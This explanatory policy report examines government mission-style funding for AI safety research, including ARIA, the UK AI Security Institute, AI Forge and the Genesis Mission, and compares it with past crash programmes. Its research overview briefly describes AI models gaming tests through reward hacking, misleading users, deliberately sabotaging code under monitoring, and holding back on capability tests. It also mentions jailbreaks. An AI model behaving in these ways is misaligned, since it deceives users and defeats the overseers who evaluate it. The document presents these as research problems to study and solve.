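# Government-funded mission-style programmes for AI safety research: design, governance and effects on international norms

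## What is a mission-style programme for AI safety research?

In a mission-style programme for AI safety research, a government funds research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm and steers it towards a stated goal. An official or small group sets the goal, picks projects that might achieve it, and moves money away from those that go badly. An alternative is simply to invite scientists to apply for grants. Britain and the United States both set up programmes of roughly this kind between 2024 and 2026. Their backers hope for methods that keep advanced AI systems safe, and some also hope that the country that develops those methods will have a large say in the rules other countries adopt.

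### Goal, budget, steering and stopping

A mission-style programme has a stated goal, a budget tied to that goal, someone with the authority to steer the work, and a way to stop it. Plenty of ordinary research funding has one or two of these features, but the combination is unusual. The goal has to be specific enough for an outsider to notice failure. "Support excellent research on machine learning" is too loose because almost any result would satisfy it. A better goal would be "find a method that detects when a language model is deliberately misleading its user", since a programme could clearly fail to achieve it. According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, every programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency whose methods other agencies have copied, begins with eight questions, known as the Heilmeier Catechism, to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Tying the budget to the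 goal, instead of to a university department or a fixed list of projects, allows the money to be redirected later.

Mission-style programmes differ most from ordinary grants in how much authority their managers have to steer research. Most academic science is funded through investigator-led grants, in which the scientist chooses the question. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) compares managers at DARPA with those at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large American funder of basic research. An NSF manager generally inherits a programme, must convene a panel of peer reviewers, and chooses projects mainly by the panel's ranking. A DARPA program manager creates the programme, can do without peer review, and in effect decides which projects begin and end, subject to the agreement of the manager's office director and the agency's director.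 The NSF's approach has an advantage in a field as unsettled as AI safety, since no official needs to know in advance which line of work is right, but it is much less suited to dropping a line of work halfway.

A mission-style project can be stopped because it isn't working, whereas an ordinary grant usually runs to the end of its term. In *The Creator experience*, a guide for the researchers it funds, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) expects that at least 30–50% of projects may change direction significantly, and that some of those changes will be closures. DARPA has a record of actual closures, including a "mechanical elephant" meant to provide transport in the jungles of Vietnam. DARPA's director, Eberhardt Rechtin, called it a "damn fool" project and ended it before Congress could look into it.

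Procurement and regulation also pursue public goals, but both need knowledge that AI safety research has yet to produce. A government can specify the bridge it wants to buy and inspect it on delivery, but nobody can yet write such a specification for an AI system that reliably does what its users intend. Similarly, a law requiring companies to prove that their most powerful models are harmless would amount to either a ban or a formality until somebody worked out what such a proof looks like.

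Economists call this way of steering research mission-oriented innovation policy. *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (Mazzucato 2018) defines it as "systemic public policies that draw on frontier knowledge to attain specific goals". Standard theory allows the state to step in when markets fail. Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues that agencies such as NASA and DARPA went further, choosing a direction and creating markets that did not exist. In this view, a mission is a portfolio of projects, some of which will fail, and officials should not punish failures made in good faith. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adds a deadline to the definition, requiring well-defined objectives within a defined time frame. It has also become wary of the term. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* counts 241 active missions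 in 2025, warns of "mission-washing" (putting the label on policies that lack the substance), and admits that missions have not yet had time to prove their effectiveness.

Most of those missions concern problems such as climate change, which require millions of people to change what they do. AI safety research is closer to what the OECD's *Enlisting actors, programmes and budgets from science, technology and innovation and beyond* describes as a challenge-based programme, which suits a narrow scientific or technological bottleneck. In such a programme, the agency's job includes redirecting money towards successes and closing down weaker areas. The fit is still awkward. Mazzucato contrasts older missions in defence, nuclear power and aerospace, where a small group of experts set the goals and spreading the results mattered little, with newer missions, where spreading the results is a central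 aim. A safety programme probably needs the expert direction of the older missions, but it also needs to spread its results, because a safety method that stays with its inventors protects only their own systems.

### What the money buys

Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, treats it as an open problem for systems more intelligent than people, and quotes the AI company Anthropic's view that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Developers train a model by rewarding it for passing tests, and the model may learn to cheat on the tests, which is called reward hacking. One open question is whether developers can train out the cheating in a way that still works on the next, larger model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that remedies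 that keep working as models grow would be evidence that alignment is relatively easy, while persistent trouble would be evidence that it is hard.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, because its answers may be misleading. They might test whether a particular pattern of activity inside the network reliably appears when the model makes a statement that contradicts information it has. If so, developers could use that pattern to check alignment without relying on the model's answers.

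Control research assumes that alignment may have failed and looks for limits and monitoring that would still prevent serious harm. For example, if a company lets an AI agent that it does not fully trust write its software, researchers might study how much of the code a person or a weaker but more trusted model must inspect to catch deliberate sabotage. The NSF uses the term a little more broadly, for tools that provide strong, verifiable evidence of bounded and reliable behaviour, and for groundwork for human control over more capable future systems.

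With robustness the difficulty comes from outside. A robust system behaves as intended in unfamiliar conditions and under attack, including attack by someone who studies its defences and adapts. Developers would like to know, for instance, whether any training method can stop a model from giving instructions for making a dangerous pathogen however cleverly a user words the request. (Researchers call a wording that gets past such training a jailbreak.)

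All of this work relies on evaluation, which measures what a system can do and what it tends to do. A control scheme is of little use if nobody can measure how much sabotage it misses. Evaluation is itself a research problem, and Hastings-Woodhouse describes the science as still nascent. When a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, for example, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the skill or is holding back. Until the tests improve, she recommends setting the thresholds for reporting a capability well below the level at which development should pause.

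### Three programmes that share the Manhattan name

Politicians and commentators have applied the name of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to quite different plans for AI, so the name is a poor guide to what a programme is for. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A more useful test is whether a programme could succeed without producing an AI system more capable than existing ones. A programme to make AI safe could, as could one that uses AI to do science, provided it led to discoveries, but a programme to build powerful AI could not.

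Samuel Hammond proposed a programme to make AI safe in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), written for an American think tank. He gave the project five jobs:

- bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols;
- build government data centres with no connection to outside networks;
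- compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities;
- give academic researchers access to the insides of large models;
- run a cloud platform on which the government could train models for its own needs.

Academic access is the part most like an ordinary research programme. Hammond's example of the work it would support was OpenAI's attempt to have GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received an explanation that accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did.

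Much of the rest of Hammond's proposal concerns oversight of AI companies rather than research funding. He would sort AI projects into green, orange and red tiers. Existing commercial uses would be green and could continue undisturbed. Companies with orange projects would have to disclose their plans and accept outside audits, and red training runs could happen only in the government's own data centres. The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under American jurisdiction. These powers make the project look largely like a licensing regime that also includes laboratories, although Hammond presents it as an alternative to reactive regulation, which he compares to looking in the rear-view mirror.

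Hammond's plan also includes building powerful AI. He wanted the government to spend several billion dollars training models far more powerful than private companies could then justify, including models that might be dangerous, because he saw no other way to learn what such models could do years before they became economical. He accepted that such a training run might lead straight to superintelligence. He argued that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, either humanity is doomed anyway or the project will find solid grounds for shutting it down. This argument omits a possibility that should worry a funder, which is that alignment is hard but solvable given enough time, and the project could leave too little time to solve it.

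The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends first that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the national security implications of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would receive multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would give the necessary supplies a "DX rating", which gives orders top priority. The programme would have a clear goal and funding, but the recommendation includes no safety objective and no condition under which the race should stop.

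Under the commission's plan, companies would do the building on contract. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more extreme case, in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should, but suggests ways to make such a project less dangerous. These include a board with legal authority to refuse a new training run, pauses that technical staff can trigger in an emergency, and checkpoints that the project may pass only after making a positive case that the next stage is safe. She would also give each line of alignment research its own team, because nobody knows which will yield results. Such a project might well employ more alignment researchers than any safety programme, but their findings would mainly inform the decision to go ahead or wait, and the leaders of a race would be under heavy pressure to go ahead.

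The Genesis Mission uses AI for science. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), President Trump's executive order, compares the effort with the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". The Department of Energy wants to double the productivity of American scientists and engineers, and the impact of their work, within ten years (McKenzie, 2025). The department is to build a platform on which AI models learn from federal scientific data and AI agents test hypotheses and automate research. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and must update the list every year. The mission therefore has a goal and people to steer it, and its funding depends on what Congress appropriates. Challenges can be dropped in the yearly update, but the order has no rule for ending the mission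 itself. It provides for cybersecurity and for vetting the platform's users, but not for research into whether the AI agents behave as intended.

### Who does the steering

Governments have organised safety research in three main forms, which differ mostly in who directs the research. At a programme-director agency, one person with a fixed term and a budget directs each programme. ARIA, which is partly modelled on DARPA, works this way. Each programme director identifies an area that looks likely to yield breakthroughs, gathers comments from researchers, publishes a thesis on the programme's objectives and approach, and then funds a portfolio of projects. ARIA is a public body sponsored by a government department, but it has a high degree of independence in its decisions.

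A state institute with a grant fund employs its own researchers and also pays others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, tests AI models, does research and funds outside work. Its testers can see where existing methods fall short, which should help them choose what to fund. They also work inside government, closer to ministers than ARIA's directors are.

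The third form is a forum of universities, companies and government agencies. In 2026 the NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing and standards centre. Representatives of frontier AI companies (the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models) met chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and robustness, which the programme will revisit every six months. University teams are to lead the projects, with access to the companies' models and computing power, and a nonprofit is to administer the forum. The research topics are those of AI safety, but the stated purpose is national security, and the organisers also hope the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies.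 Whether AI Forge counts as a safety programme therefore depends partly on which projects the forum chooses.

### Norms and standards

People who hope that such programmes will have influence abroad conflate norms and standards. A norm is a shared expectation among states or companies about how they should behave. A standard is a written technical specification or test that others adopt by law, through a standards body or by common use. For example, "developers should check a model for dangerous abilities as they scale it up" is a norm. A standard for those checks would have to state which abilities to check for, which tests to use, how often to run them, and what result counts as a pass.

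The safety policies of the leading AI companies show how a norm can exist without a standard. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, three of these companies had committed by September 2025 to repeating their evaluations as they increased "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. But OpenAI set the interval at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

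A rule can be legally binding without setting a common safety standard. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report their safety-test results for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it did not require any particular test. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and recommends that companies decide their own "risk tolerances", so two companies could both follow it and still disagree about whether the same model was safe to release.

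## Why should governments pay when companies and charities already do?

AI safety research already has wealthy backers. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest charitable funder, committed $351 million to AI safety and security in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Anthropic's operating expenses alone exceeded $12 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The British government, by comparison, had planned to give AISI £60 million a year. Since others have the money, governments that want to justify paying need to show that companies and charities leave valuable research undone, and that public money would get it done. This is probably true of research that helps a company's rivals or delays its releases, and much less often true of research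 that improves its products.

### Why a firm may turn down research worth doing

A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that its owner can't easily keep from anyone. Published safety research is close to a pure public good. A company that publishes a reliable test for whether a model is misleading its users pays the whole cost of developing the test but gets only part of the benefit, because rivals can run it the next day and people who have never bought an AI product are a little safer too.

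As an invented example, suppose a safety method costs £10m to develop and averts £40m of expected loss, for instance by cutting the chance of a £4bn accident by one percentage point. Society gains £30m if anyone develops it. A firm, however, will compare the £10m with its own gain, perhaps from fewer lawsuits or more trusting customers. A firm that captures 15% of the benefit gains £6m and will turn the method down, while one that captures 30% gains £12m and will go ahead without help. In general, a method that costs C and averts an expected loss of V benefits society when V is greater than C, but a firm that captures a share s of that benefit pays for it only when sV is greater than C. Here, s must exceed 10/40, or 25%.

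A government wouldn't need to pay the whole cost. A little over £4m would be enough to persuade a firm that captures 15% of the benefit to fund the rest. But the firm knows its share much better than the government does, and a firm that captures 30% has an incentive to claim 15% to get the subsidy.

Firms could also share the cost. Four firms that each capture 15% would gain £24m between them and could split the bill at £2.5m each, but each would do better still if the other three paid. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, set up a pooled AI Safety Fund in October 2023, but it was small, at a little over $10 million. It has announced no grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funding in the field. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a law requiring AI companies to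 insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, which would in effect make them join a shared safety research venture. Even so, the paper regards public grants as essential for exploratory research, because the costs come at the start and the results benefit everyone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international panel's review of the evidence, gives reasons to think that firms often capture only a small share of the benefits of safety research. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm.

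A firm's incentive to invest in safety also depends on its place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The supplier may invest less in safety than would be best for the market as a whole, because it isn't fully compensated for the surplus its safety work creates. Competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. If this analysis is right, public money would do more good if spent on the safety of the underlying language models than on that of the products.

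All of this is theory. The panel's previous review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), draws on studies of other industries with high fixed costs and strong network effects, where fierce competition tends to reduce spending on safety. It adds that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. So economists have good reason to expect underinvestment, but they can't tell from this how large it is.

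### What public money adds

Additionality is the research that would not have happened without public money. In the example, a £10m grant to the firm that captures 15% is fully additional, since it funds a method that nobody would otherwise have developed. The same grant to the firm that captures 30% has no additionality, because that firm would have developed the method anyway. It now has £10m to spend on something else, possibly a more powerful model.

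Officials will rarely know which firm they are dealing with, so they have to estimate p, the chance that a company or charity would have paid for the method. The expected benefit of the grant is (1 − p) × £40m. At p = 50% this is £20m, twice the cost, and the grant breaks even at p = 75%. So a government can tolerate a fairly high chance of paying for something that would have happened anyway, if the research is valuable enough. But V, the loss averted, is little more than a guess for the worst AI accidents, and an enthusiastic official can justify almost any grant by guessing high.

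The value of a grant also depends on how much sooner it produces a method. If a company would have developed the same method two years later, evaluators should credit the grant only with the losses averted in those two years. Those losses could still be large, because AI advances quickly.

### Research that companies have reason to avoid

Some safety research would cost a company far more than the researchers' salaries. Suppose the £10m method also delays a release, and the firm loses £5m in sales. The firm that captures 30% would give up £15m to gain £12m, so it would turn the project down, although society would still be £25m better off after counting the lost sales. Computing power creates a similar conflict. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from research into more capable systems. Taking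 it from customers reduces the service they get now, and taking it from capability research delays the benefits of more capable systems. A company under competitive pressure will be reluctant to do either.

Other work has no obvious buyer. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that many important AI problems in national security "lack immediate commercial applications". An agency announcing a programme would be expected to say this, but the argument is plausible for at least some of the programme's topics. For example, a military commander may be unable to accept a model that occasionally fails under a determined attack, even if a company selling a chatbot can.

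The public also needs findings from people who don't work for AI companies. A company that investigates whether its own model is dangerous has a large financial interest in the answer, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its reassurances are honest. Charities can pay for independent work, and some limit their financial ties to AI companies. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient Giving by default gives away its equity in the AI companies it invests in. But the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to be the second-largest funder in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Many governments have an interest too, because they want a domestic AI industry, but they don't usually depend on one company's share price.

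Governments have two further advantages that companies and charities lack. They hold secrets, such as intelligence on how foreign states attack computer systems, which they can share with cleared researchers. They can also pass laws, though laws are of little use without people who understand what they are regulating. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) illustrates this with an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but these achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors, initially just four for thousands of mills. Narayan, Britain's AI minister, sees the hundred or more technical experts at the AI Security Institute as playing a similar role. The institute tells the British and allied governments what its testers learn, and governments can turn those findings into law,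 which a charity employing the same experts could not do.

### How much do companies already do?

Companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a company could lose its users' trust by releasing a risky model, and that over the long run this incentive may be stronger than short-term competition suggests. Companies have invested heavily in safety work that improves their products. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of the field's events, grants and publications, records 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time the method had become standard practice.

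Companies seem to lead AI research without doing most of the published work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they publish fewer papers on generative AI than universities do, but that their papers receive far more citations. Their lead in total citations was even larger in safety and reliability. A company paper was also several times as likely as an academic one to be among the 1% most cited, even after allowing for its topic. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) covers AI research in general and finds that public and non-profit bodies are its main funders, while large technology companies fund about 10% of papers. That study counts only the direct funding that authors acknowledge, so it misses much of what companies' own employees write. Neither study can count research that companies don't publish.

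Public money may add little to interpretability research. The *Genealogy* finds that papers on it rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, while grants specifically for interpretability came to only about $1 million. The grant figure is surely too low because it leaves out general support for organisations, but other sources, probably companies and ordinary university budgets, must have paid for most of the work. This weakens the case for AI Forge, which also funds interpretability. DARPA responds that it wants methods that work in military operations as well as in routine settings. How much the programme adds in this area depends largely on whether its projects keep to that aim.

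Companies can also change their minds about funding safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on aligning systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of leading developers' voluntary safety measures, and it warns that a firm that invests heavily in reducing risk may fall behind rivals that put speed first. Companies do have a commercial incentive to fund safety research, but it is weakest for research whose findings would give them a reason to wait.

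### Charities have more money than they can easily spend

Supporters of public programmes sometimes argue that only a state can pay on the scale required, but this argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. AISI's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million), was larger than that, and ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was several times larger. Coefficient's own 2024 total of $168 million doesn't conflict with Transformer's estimate, because it also covers security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training new researchers.

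Since then charitable giving has grown sharply. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than AISI's planned budget for the next four years. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist in July 2025. Manifund's estimates for 13 funders add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with less than $600 million for 2025. The true totals are somewhat lower because some funders give through others, and several of the 2026 figures are targets.

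Charities may now be short mainly of people who can choose projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, with most of the money waiting on a tiny number of advisers. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Job advertisements tend to stress how much the job matters, but Coefficient also names staff time as its main constraint when describing its own growth. If this is right, a government that only adds money will achieve little. It would do better to add capable people who find and steer projects, although it will be competing with the charities to hire them.

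Some problems still need large sums. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on research priorities in AI reliability and security classed an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. Charities can now afford many projects of that size. According to the survey's report, government has a special role in important but harder areas, such as securing the supply chain for AI systems, which may need large investments over a long period. Charitable funding can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in half a year before the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, and some recipients had to return their grants. Manifund expects more than half of the giving in 2026 to come from Coefficient, so the field still depends heavily on one funder.

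### What governments have committed

Public announcements tend to overstate how much new money there is, as AISI's funding shows. DSIT, the British science and technology department, allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, a small annual cut. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the four-year total of £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, not as an addition to it. The first clear increase came in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. That is about a fifth of a package worth around £600 million, much of which goes to biosecurity, cyber defence and support for British companies.

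The same package also adds computing credits to cash, which is a second common source of confusion. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a new laboratory as backed by up to £300 million, but only £100 million of this is public money. The rest is up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in credits for using their models. Companies normally value credits at the price they charge, which is more than the credits cost them to provide. Credits can't pay salaries, and a researcher can't spend one company's credits on testing another company's model.

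Public commitments to AI safety research, and two neighbouring programmes, as of November 2026:

| Country | Programme | Sum | Where the money comes from | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | ARIA's Safeguarded AI, announced 2024 | £59m | ARIA's budget | Cash | Transformer |
| UK | AISI, 2025/26 | £66m | Department's budget | Cash | DSIT |
| UK | AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m | Part of the £2bn for the AI action plan | Cash | DSIT |
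| UK | AISI, October 2026 | £120m | New money | Cash | HM Treasury |
| UK and partners | Alignment Project | Over £27m | Governments, charities and companies; overlaps with other rows | Cash and computing | Manifund |
| US | NSF safety grants, to June 2026 | $20m | NSF | Cash | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| US | AI Forge, second round, November 2026 | About $1.5m per award | DARPA and NSF programme | Research awards | Manifund |
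| Canada | Safety grants, to June 2026 | US$36.5m | National government | Cash | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| Australia | Safety grants, to June 2026 | US$19.7m | National government | Cash | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| UK (AI for biosecurity) | AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 | £100m, plus up to £200m from companies | New money | Cash, plus mostly credits | Cabinet Office |
| US (AI for science) | Genesis Mission, July 2026 | Over $5bn | Existing agencies | Awards, data and facilities | Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* |

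Charities are well ahead of governments in funding AI safety when the count extends beyond itemised grants. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this seems to be because it counts only itemised grants. Its dataset contains about $335 million of these from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, whereas Coefficient alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. AISI's £240 million and £120 million total about $480 million, less than half of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

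Companies' budgets are larger again. Anthropic's $12 billion covers everything from salaries to computing, and the share that counts as safety research depends on the definition. If that share were only 1%, it would be $120 million, more than AISI's whole budget for 2025/26. Companies also give to public programmes in kind. According to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026), Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety of AI agents. This should help academics who can't afford to run large experiments, but the benefit may be limited. In the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, extra computing adds relatively little when much of the progress in safety would happen without it.

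The Genesis Mission is much larger, but it is a science programme, so its funding doesn't belong in a total for AI safety. In July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to it and selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October.

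The $5 billion isn't clearly new money either. Kovac reports that it will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Some scientists may end up working on a different subject with the same budget. The White House found the $5 billion within about eight months of launching the mission, which suggests that the much smaller American sums for safety reflect its priorities more than a lack of money.

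## What do earlier crash programmes show, and does the comparison with AI safety hold?

People who want governments to spend heavily on AI safety often point to crash programmes that worked, such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. These programmes show that a government can quickly turn a known scientific principle into a working machine if it spends enough. Some AI safety problems are similar, but the central one, finding out whether a highly capable AI system is aligned, probably isn't, because nobody has a test that would reliably show success.

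### Four programmes that met their goals

The Manhattan Project set out to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. The US Army took charge in 1942 and exploded a test bomb in July 1945, less than three years later. General Leslie Groves controlled the money, the sites and the contractors, and answered to a small committee, while the physicist Robert Oppenheimer ran the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the cost at $24 billion in 2023 dollars. Only about 4% of the money went to Los Alamos, and most of the rest paid for factories to make uranium and plutonium fuel. Groves didn't know which production method would work, so he paid for several at once. When tests in 1944 showed that the simpler bomb design would fail with plutonium, Oppenheimer quickly reorganised the laboratory around a harder one. But the project had no rule for stopping,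 and work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

In May 1961, President Kennedy set Apollo the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the decade ended. NASA did so in July 1969, at a total cost of about $25 billion in the dollars of the time. NASA's yearly budget peaked in 1966 at about $51 billion in 2021 dollars, or 4.4% of federal spending (Kantor and Whalley, *Moonshot*, 2023). NASA directed the programme but contracted out most of the work. In 1965 it had 34,300 employees, and its contractors had 376,700.

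Operation Warp Speed aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid-19 vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021. It began in May 2020 under Moncef Slaoui, a former drug-company executive, and Gustave Perna, an army general who specialised in logistics. Its budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion. The programme backed six main candidates, two from each of three vaccine technologies. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. The risks were not fully independent, since all six vaccines targeted the same viral protein, but backing several candidates still raised the chance that at least one would work.

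Warp Speed also removed much of the companies' financial risk. It paid Moderna to run trials and build up production before anyone knew whether its vaccine worked. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020 and a third in February 2021. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than three million had received a dose by then.

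DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) was tiny by comparison, but it is the closest of the four to AI safety research because it tried to make existing kinds of machine safer. Its researchers used formal methods, which means they stated mathematically what a program must do, then showed that it does so with a proof that a computer can check. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work from the viewpoint of its three program managers. DARPA first gave professional hackers, the "Red Team", six weeks with several vehicles and their source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in all of them and could take over a small quadcopter drone in flight. The researchers then had three 18-month phases to rebuild the software, and had to hand over working vehicles for attack in each phase. In the first phase they wrote about 80,000 lines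 of high-assurance code for the quadcopter and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without the right credentials. The Red Team spent another six weeks on it and failed to get in.

In a harder test during the second phase, the researchers put an unverified camera program in its own partition beside the verified flight software, because real vehicles contain old software that is too expensive to rewrite. They then gave the Red Team full control of that partition. The attackers destroyed the camera program but could not break out of the partition or disturb the flight. Boeing's Little Bird helicopter passed the same test. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the Red Team also failed when it later attacked the helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard.

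HACMS finished in April 2017, according to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, one of the research groups involved. Security Affairs, a trade news site, had reported an early estimate of $60 million over four years. The cost was probably higher. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) lists $23.9 million for 2014, $24.0 million for 2015 and a planned $34.5 million for 2016, or about $82 million for those three years alone.

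Adoption was slow. Fisher and her co-managers hoped that military contracts would begin to require proofs of correctness, and that companies would then use the same skills to make safer insulin pumps and pacemakers. The legal result Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* is a clause that directs the US defence department to study such tools but does not require their use. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, Fisher was head of a DARPA office years later and still organising demonstrations to persuade the armed services, beginning with the Reaper drone.

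In all four cases, earlier research had removed much of the scientific doubt. British physicists had calculated by 1941 that a bomb was feasible. NASA, as Kantor and Whalley put it, was "harvesting" technology from firms that already specialised in the building blocks. DARPA had backed the mRNA technology behind the first two Covid-19 vaccines about a decade before they were needed, according to *A New Model for Philanthropy?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Fisher and colleagues write that DARPA's decision to fund HACMS depended on two existing pieces of verified software: seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. Alignment research has nothing comparable yet, since no one has shown, even on a small scale, how to prove that a highly capable model is aligned.

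### Did the wider economy benefit?

Politicians often justify crash programmes by their side effects, such as new industries and faster growth. Economists have found large side effects from American research in the Second World War but only modest ones from the space race.

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran most American wartime research outside the military's own laboratories, including work on radar and penicillin, and oversaw the atomic bomb project before the Army took over. It spent roughly half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected data on all the inventions OSRD funded and tracked the places and technologies that received the money. They found that the contracts created clusters of invention across the country, along with more high-technology start-ups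 and jobs, and that these effects persisted until at least the 1970s. The clusters seem to have kept growing because inventors and firms benefit from being near one another. But the war also changed much else, so it is hard to be sure how much of this the contracts caused.

To study the space race, Kantor and Whalley had to separate NASA's effect from the growth its contractors would have had anyway. They searched American patents from before 1958 for space technologies listed in declassified CIA reports on the Soviet programme. This let them identify which industries in which counties already had relevant skills, without relying on NASA's own choices. They then compared these places with others, using manufacturing data from 1947 to 1992. A dollar of NASA contract spending raised local manufacturing output by about $1.60, similar to the $1.80 estimate they cite for government spending in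 general. They found no evidence that nearby firms became more productive by learning from NASA's contractors.

These estimates omit research at universities and NASA's own centres, the spread of technology abroad, and benefits outside manufacturing. Still, the published version of Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2025) describes the programme's economic effects as "only modest", where the draft had called them "meaningful". Kantor told Florida State University (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were real but that the economic ones were much more targeted than people assume. The economic historian Robert Fogel had already questioned in 1966 whether mission research would produce commercially useful technology, and surveys of space scientists soon after the space race suggested that NASA's contribution to most technologies was incremental.

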